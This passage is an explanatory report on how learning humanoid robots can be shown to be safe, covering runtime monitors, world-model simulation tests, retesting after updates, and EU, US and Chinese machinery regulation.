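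One of the paper's examples is a household robot that cleans, fetches things and moves around people without harming them. Its world model would cover the layouts of homes and the robot's constraints. This sketch leaves out the two hardest parts, which are defining harm and modelling what happens when the robot touches someone.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because a developer must then show that the world model matches a complicated and partly unknown world. He would rather developers put that effort directly into working out what could go wrong. He also considers networks with billions of weights far too large for formal verification, though checking outputs avoids part of that difficulty.

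In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies that an imprecise model can still support a valid guarantee, as long as it includes everything that could really happen. For example, instead of predicting where a person will walk, a model could allow for them moving in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. If a robot moving at 1 metre per second slows steadily to a stop in one second, it travels 0.5 metres while the person covers up to 2. Braking from 2.5 metres away therefore guarantees that the robot has stopped by the time they could touch.

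This reply works well for keeping a robot away from people, but such a robot could never hand anyone a cup. To touch people safely, a robot needs a model of contact that is both valid and narrow enough to be useful. Ammann's own example, Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, shows the difficulty. Its developers used three extra springs to approximate the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it has no certified error limit.

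Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At 50 steps a second, an hour contains 180,000 steps, so guaranteeing a 99% chance of staying safe for that hour would require ε to be below about one in 18 million. Establishing such a low error rate seems very hard for a model of a robot's foot on an unfamiliar carpet.

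They reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that they at least state theirs openly. This is an advantage, because a regulator can challenge a written friction limit more easily than an assumption hidden in training data. But stating the assumptions does not supply the missing contact model. For now, the objection rules out a general guarantee that a humanoid will not hurt anyone, but it is much weaker against narrow guarantees about braking distance or joint speed.

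The main public programme behind the idea has also changed direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes how the British research agency broadened its work from the control of physical systems to mathematical assurance in general, with a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration. The programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, names cybersecurity as the initial focus and moves £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. A major reason for the change was that AI progressed faster than the agency expected. AI can make proofs much easier to produce, but someone still has to measure a robot's physical properties, such as how its feet grip the floor.

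### Letting a simpler controller take over

Runtime assurance lets a complex policy run without proof that it is safe. While the policy runs, a monitor checks whether a simpler, verified controller could still bring the robot to safety. If the next command would make that impossible, the simpler controller takes over before the robot carries it out. Engineers call this a simplex architecture. Ammann points out that the complex policy then needs checking only a step or two ahead, because the simpler controller can always bring the robot back to safety.

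For a humanoid, the simpler controller has to keep the robot balanced while it stops. Sun and colleagues' fallback is a separate policy that brings a Unitree G1 to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. PRISM, the stopping monitor from the previous section, estimates

V(x) = probability that the robot reaches this stance in time, without a fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation, if the fallback starts in state x

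The researchers recorded the G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. In simulation, they started the fallback policy from many moments in the recording and trained a network on the results. The fallback policy had been trained without obstacles. Stopping was riskiest during picking and placing, because an arm could swing into an obstacle while the legs stood still.

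Most moments were easy to classify, so PRISM collected extra examples where its predictions were poor. With 7,339 examples, it recognised 87.9% of the unsafe states in simulation. Uniform sampling recognised 78.3% with about as many examples, and needed 12,564 to reach 89.2%.

The threshold determines how cautious the monitor is. The table shows results for three settings in simulation and the result on states recorded from the real robot during five new runs.

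| Test | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, cautious setting | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Simulation, middle setting | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Simulation, permissive setting | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| States from the real robot | 94.1% | 70.0% |

On the real robot's data, the monitor missed about one in 17 unsafe states and raised a false alarm for three in ten safe ones. This test also used simulated stops to label each state as safe or unsafe, so it does not show how often the physical robot would have stopped safely. In another simulation, the monitor recognised only 74.7% of unsafe states on a floor with more grip, down from 88.8%. The feet slid less during the abrupt stop, so the robot was more likely to tip over.

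Sun and colleagues argue that a rate above 99% meets the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2, a level used in industrial safety standards. That claim goes too far because the rate comes from one simulated task and covers only the monitor's classifications, not the sensors, the computer or the fallback. At the cautious setting, the monitor also rejects 38% of safe states.

The larger problem is that the fallback and the monitor are both learned, whereas the usual argument for runtime assurance depends on a verified backup. The design is still useful because engineers can test one fixed stopping behaviour much more thoroughly than everything the main policy might do, but for a humanoid, the evidence that the backup works is also statistical.

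### Testing inside a learned simulator

Some tests are too dangerous to run on a real robot, such as checking whether it will grab an object a person is holding. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team used a video-predicting world model instead. They further trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot data so that it could predict four camera views from a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. The policy receives the predicted images and chooses the robot's next movement, which the model uses to predict more images.

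The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials on ALOHA 2, a stationary robot with two arms. In familiar conditions, they compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

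The simulator also helped predict performance in less familiar scenes. The team edited the starting images to add coloured cloths, soft toys or new objects, then recreated the scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would reduce performance least, a new background more, and a new target object most. Across these conditions, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. The videos also showed a reason for failure, with the robot reaching for a more familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

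Ranking policies correctly is enough to choose between them, but not to set a limit on how often they fail. Suppose three policies have predicted success rates of 40%, 50% and 60% and real rates of 60%, 70% and 80%. The ranking is perfect, but every prediction is 20 percentage points too low. Engineers can correct such an error with real trials, and Snyder and colleagues mention statistical methods that combine a small hardware test with a large simulated one. The uncertainty in the correction still depends on the number of real trials, so millions of simulated successes alone cannot establish 99.9% reliability.

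#### Finding hazards, and missing them

The team also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. One AI model generated scenes with hazards, and another checked that the danger depended on both the image and the instruction. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop when told to, even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. The team used props to reproduce both failures on the real robot.

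A simulated failure is therefore a good reason to run a careful real test, but success in simulation is much weaker evidence of safety. The model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere and simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects. Like the video models described earlier, it also gave no measure of force.

Shared errors are a more serious danger. If a policy has practised inside a world model, it may have learned to exploit the model's mistakes, and a test in the same model will reward it for doing so again. The policies in this study had learned from real demonstrations, so Veo might rank policies trained inside it less accurately. A separate simulator is a better test, but it can have the same errors as the world model if its developers used similar data. For example, if neither dataset includes a person tripping over the robot, neither simulator is likely to predict that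 accident well.

*World Model for Robot Learning*, a 2026 survey by Hou, Li and colleagues, lists keeping long predictions stable and improving evaluation methods among the field's open problems. Both matter more for a humanoid, because its faults may take minutes to appear and it can fall at any moment. The Veo tests did not cover walking or balance.

### What remains proven after an update?

A trial result applies to the weights the robot used in that trial. Fine-tuning can leave most behaviour unchanged, but the developer can't infer this from how few weights changed or from a higher success rate. The earlier results still help predict how the fine-tuned version will behave, but the upper limit on the failure rate calculated from them no longer applies.

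A full retest restores the evidence but takes time. At the pace of Humanoid's tote-lifting robot, 2,995 attempts would take about 11 hours. The same number of phone-packing attempts, at two and a half minutes each, would take 125 hours, plus the time to reset the table. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers have to repeat such tests for each new system, whereas they could reuse a good specification and proof method. This reuse is an advantage of formal verification where it works.

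| Approach | What it shows about the new weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full retest | As much as the original test did | Too slow for frequent updates |
| Regression test | Whether known failures have returned | May miss new or rare faults |
| Staged release | How a small fleet performs in real conditions | People may encounter a fault first |
| Bounded update | How far behaviour can move from the tested version | Useful limits allow little learning |

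A regression test runs the old and new weights through the same fixed set of situations, including past failures. N-SCORE could speed up the comparison if developers reversed it to look for evidence that the new policy is worse. Finding no such evidence would not prove that the two policies are equally safe. A tester again needs 2,995 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of a fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. The test also becomes less informative if developers keep adjusting the policy until it passes.

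Staged release tests the policy with real customers, floors and lighting, which no laboratory fully reproduces. Developers can run a frozen baseline alongside the policy, as Humanoid does in training, but a small trial can still miss a rare fault.

Bounded updates limit the change itself. Suppose that in every situation, the probability of any set of actions differs by at most ε between the old and new policies. Over T steps, the probability of an accident can then rise by at most Tε:

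p_new ≤ p_old + Tε

For a five-second movement at 50 steps a second, T is 250. If ε is 0.001, the accident probability could rise by up to 25 percentage points. To keep the increase below 0.1 percentage points, ε could be no more than four in a million, which leaves the policy little room to learn. PPO's clipping doesn't provide even this guarantee, because it discourages large changes without preventing them.

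Developers can instead limit the physical size of a correction, say to 2 degrees at each joint. A 2-degree change at the shoulder of a straight 60-centimetre arm moves the hand by about 2 centimetres. The effect is easy to check when the robot is reaching across an empty table, but a small change at the ankle can make the robot fall when it is trying to regain its balance.

When a robot's weights are updated often, the most practical choice is to run regression tests after each update, then release the new weights in stages, and repeat the full test after larger changes. Permission to operate could also expire unless the robot passes a new check. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest such time limits, with a switch to a safe mode if verification fails.

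If developers keep force limits, safety filters and the fallback controller separate from the weights being trained, more of the earlier evidence can still apply after an update. For example, a test of the G1's stopping policy remains relevant if only the policy for carrying objects changes. But PRISM, like SHIELD's filter, can become outdated, because it was trained on states that the old carrying policy produced.

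## What do standards and laws require of a robot that keeps learning?

Whether developers must retest a robot after every update depends on the law where the robot works. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, has rules specifically for machines that learn. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Robots that makers lawfully put on the EU market before that date can stay on sale.

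### How a machine is normally certified

The regulation keeps the basic procedure that machine makers already follow:

1. The maker defines the machine's limits, including its intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee.
2. It lists the hazards and estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be.
3. It removes what hazards it can through design, adds protection against the rest, and warns users about any remaining risk.
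4. It puts the design, risk assessment and test results in a technical file, signs a declaration that the machine meets the legal requirements, and attaches the CE mark.

For most machines, the maker does all this itself. For some categories, a notified body (an independent testing organisation authorised by the government) must check the work. In one common procedure, the body examines the technical file and a specimen of the machine, then issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. The maker must ensure that every machine it produces matches the specimen.

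Learning undermines that match because an updated robot can behave differently from the specimen even if its hardware is identical. Learning can also leave the list of hazards incomplete, as with the robot that learned to push cans instead of lifting them.

Under the European Union's regulation, the maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as "an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. According to the preamble, it should also cover software updates that the maker already foresees. Makers can assess a planned increase in speed this way, but for a method that nobody has thought of, engineers can only assess outer limits, such as the highest speed and force that the hardware or a separate safety system will allow.

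### Standards for robots that can fall

Standards are voluntary, but they make compliance easier to prove. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. When the Machinery Expert Group, which advises the Commission, met in April 2026, the Commission had not yet cited any standards under the new regulation, but it intended to carry over most of those from the old directive (CECE, *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, 2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until the new citations appear, and to consider the latest science and technology as well to avoid liability.

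The established standards leave a gap for humanoids in factories. The British standards body BSI notes that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and that ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from moving around | Revised in 2025 |
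| ISO 13482 | Service robots, such as household helpers | Industrial settings | First published in 2014 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced | Homes, public places, and robots that an operator steers entirely | Committee draft in mid-2026 |

Which of these standards applies depends on where a robot works and how it moves, whether or not its controller was learned. The scope ISO has published for the draft puts a humanoid with a hand-written balance program in the same category as one with a neural network. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would not cover robots in parks and shops.

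ISO 25785-1 is still a committee draft and has to go through a wider consultation and final approval, so it is very unlikely to be ready when the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. The drafting is slow partly because it depends on international consensus. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the work, describes the central difficulty as designing safety systems for machines that can lose their stability.

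### When an outside body must check the robot

The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of systems that perform safety functions through machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A safety function carries out a protective measure, so its failure could increase a risk. A learned person detector that makes the robot slow down performs a safety function, but a VLA that decides how to fold a shirt normally does not, even if it keeps learning.

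The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advises testing organisations to assess only the embedded learning system, not the complete machine (*Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2026). A humanoid's person detector could therefore be approved even though no outsider has examined the robot's manipulation policy.

A learned balance policy is harder to classify. It could count as ordinary control, because the robot needs it to walk, or as a protective measure, because it keeps the robot from falling on people. A separate policy used only to bring the robot to a safe stop, like the one Sun and colleagues tested on the G1, would more clearly have a safety function.

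The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek, which sells testing services, argues in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* that even a model with fixed weights may qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. On that reading, almost every learned safety function needs outside assessment. A narrower reading, which includes only systems that keep changing after sale, fits the ordinary meaning of the words better. But under it, a maker could send out new fixed weights every month and argue that the machine never evolves by itself.

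The Commission's official guide may settle whether a maker must involve a notified body for a person detector that was trained with machine learning but no longer learns, although the guide will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group approved four chapters of the official guide on 5 November 2026. They cover cybersecurity and some requirements for control systems, but the official guide's editors had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions. For now, a cautious maker of such a detector would involve a notified body anyway.

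### What learning may change, and what the robot must record

The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the robot nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. The control system must keep a self-evolving machine within "its defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

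These limits are fairly clear for a humanoid that carries containers between two marked areas. It may learn a better grip or a smoother turn, but it may not take a short cut through the canteen. The limits are much less clear for a humanoid that is supposed to follow any spoken instruction, because a task definition such as "household work" rules out very little.

The European Union also requires records that would help investigators after an accident:

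| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | 5 years from the upload |
| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines | 1 year from collection |
| Technical file | 10 years after the machine goes on the market or into service |

The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to its installed software. National authorities can request the two logs only to check whether the machine complies, so the rules do not create a public record of accidents. The five-year log covers safety software, so it might not include every version of a policy for a task such as folding shirts.

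Some older requirements fit humanoids badly, whether or not the robots learn. A power failure must not create a hazard, and the motors must normally lose power once the machine has stopped, but a standing humanoid would fall without power. The regulation allows a stop that keeps the motors powered if the machine monitors and maintains the stop. Where current technology cannot fully meet a requirement, the maker must come as close as possible. A robot that kneels before its motors switch off comes closer to meeting these requirements than one that stays standing.

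### How the AI Act fits in

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, and machinery would originally have had to meet them alongside the machinery rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026, so most of the Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

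The additions must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Compulsory reports would be valuable because existing registers of humanoid accidents rely heavily on news stories and viral videos.

EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the change is meant to reorganise makers' obligations rather than remove them. How well it works will depend on what the Commission writes. A learning safety system must meet the Machinery Regulation's own requirements from January 2027, but the more detailed requirements for high-risk AI may not apply until August 2028, which would leave a gap of more than 18 months.

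The Omnibus also changed the definition of "safety component", which affects what AI systems will face the new requirements. The term covers a component that is meant to reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A walking policy seems to fit the second part, since a heavy robot can fall on someone if the policy fails. But the preamble emphasises the developer's intended purpose and excludes AI that solely improves performance or convenience. Makers and authorities could therefore disagree about whether a policy is a safety component if its stated purpose is only to make the robot walk.

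### When an update counts as a substantial modification

An update to a robot already on the market or in service is a "substantial modification" only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The robot then needs new guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or new measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

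Anyone who makes such a modification legally becomes the manufacturer and must reassess the affected machine. Private individuals who modify their own robots for their own use are exempt.

Suppose a factory buys a fleet of humanoids in 2027, and the robots later receive new weights, trained on their own recordings, that raise their walking speed from 1 to 1.5 metres per second. Each robot can slow by 1 metre per second every second, and its sensors detect people up to 3 metres away. If a person approaches at 2 metres per second, a robot walking at the original speed must start braking when the person is 2.5 metres away, as in the earlier braking example. At the new speed, the robot needs 1.5 seconds and 1.1 metres to stop, and the person covers 3 metres in that time, so it must start braking at 4.1 metres, which is beyond the range of its sensors.

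Who must act depends on who changed the robot and what the maker had planned.

| Situation | Who must act | Basis in the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The maker assessed the higher speed before sale and fitted suitable sensors | The maker checks that the update stays within the assessed limits | Risk assessment, Annex III |
| The maker sends the faster weights without having assessed that speed | The maker reassesses the robots, and corrects or recalls any that do not comply | Article 10, and possibly Article 18 |
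| The update also changes a learned person detector with a type-examination certificate | The maker tells the notified body and gets additional approval if the change may affect compliance | Annex VII |
| The factory trains and installs the faster weights against the maker's plans, and has to add longer-range sensors to the safety system | The factory becomes the manufacturer and reassesses the robots | Article 18 |
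| The factory installs its own weights, but they create no new hazard and increase no risk | Nobody has to repeat the assessment, though the factory keeps its duties as an employer | Article 3 |

If the factory only supplies recordings and the maker trains and distributes the weights, the maker remains responsible. If the factory hires a contractor to make a change the maker did not plan, the contractor may become the manufacturer. A company that builds humanoids only for its own factories is also a manufacturer and must follow the rules.

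The second row is uncertain because the definition does not specify when the maker must have foreseen the update. The preamble's section on risk assessment refers to updates foreseen when the machine goes on the market. If the same timing applies here, an update from the maker that was not foreseen by then could be a substantial modification. CECE reports that the expert group's editors were still drafting guidance on this in April 2026.

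A maker that often updates a learned safety function could choose the full quality assurance procedure instead. The notified body then approves and monitors the maker's system for design, production and testing, rather than certifying a specimen. This seems better suited to frequent updates, because the maker can keep the same testing process when the weights change.

### Who pays after an accident

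Liability for an injury is a separate question from certification. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A court deciding whether a robot was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A maker that still controls the updates cannot escape liability just because the defect appeared after the sale. The maker therefore has a reason to keep old weights and test results even where the Machinery Regulation does not require a new assessment.

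### The United States and China

The United States has no general equivalent of the CE mark for machinery. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, including hazards from humanoids. The US version of ISO 10218 is voluntary. State product liability law may allow an injured person to sue the robot's maker over a defective design or an inadequate warning.

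In the factory example, the American employer would have to judge whether the faster robots create a hazard it should recognise. This approach is more flexible than the European procedure, but the employer may find out whether it judged correctly only after an inspection or a lawsuit.

China is developing standards specifically for humanoids. Its industry ministry set up a committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI in late 2025, and in early 2026 the committee published a framework for future standards that includes safety and ethics. Such a framework organises standards that experts still have to write, so it does not specify how a maker should test a new set of weights. Chinese standards can be mandatory or recommended, and only mandatory ones bind every maker.

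### Too slow or too strict?

Industry groups have mainly objected to duplication. In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of separate assessments under the AI Act and the machinery rules, and estimated that this would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. It is reasonable to object to paying twice for much the same check, but that does not show that a single check is too strict. The estimate also comes from an organisation that lobbied for the change.

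In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months but finds the safety standards far from ready. Sárosi's review also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

Erikk Cass of the company iMerit, whom Koetsier cites, argues that robots must learn from every unexpected situation and failure, as self-driving cars do. He would trust a company that can demonstrate this learning cycle more than one with an impressive video. Continual learning conflicts with a procedure that certifies a fixed specimen. It is easier to reconcile with the Machinery Regulation, because a fleet can keep learning its tasks with little outside supervision as long as its safety functions stay within their assessed limits.

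The rules for factory robots therefore look late rather than too strict. The requirement to fix safety limits before learning starts is sensible, but makers still lack a finished standard for balancing robots and an agreed definition of "self-evolving".

The rules are weaker outside factories. A home humanoid might count as a household appliance, which the Machinery Regulation leaves to other EU laws on electrical and radio equipment. Companies may show machines that do not comply at trade fairs and demonstrations if a visible sign says so, but they must still take adequate measures to protect people. Several of the reported injuries happened at public shows.

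The Commission can add a category of machinery, such as humanoids, to the list that requires outside assessment without a new law. The category must present a serious risk, and existing methods of assessing that risk must be uncertain. The Commission must also consider data on accidents and near misses. According to CECE, participants at the expert group's April meeting noted that such data are limited at EU level.
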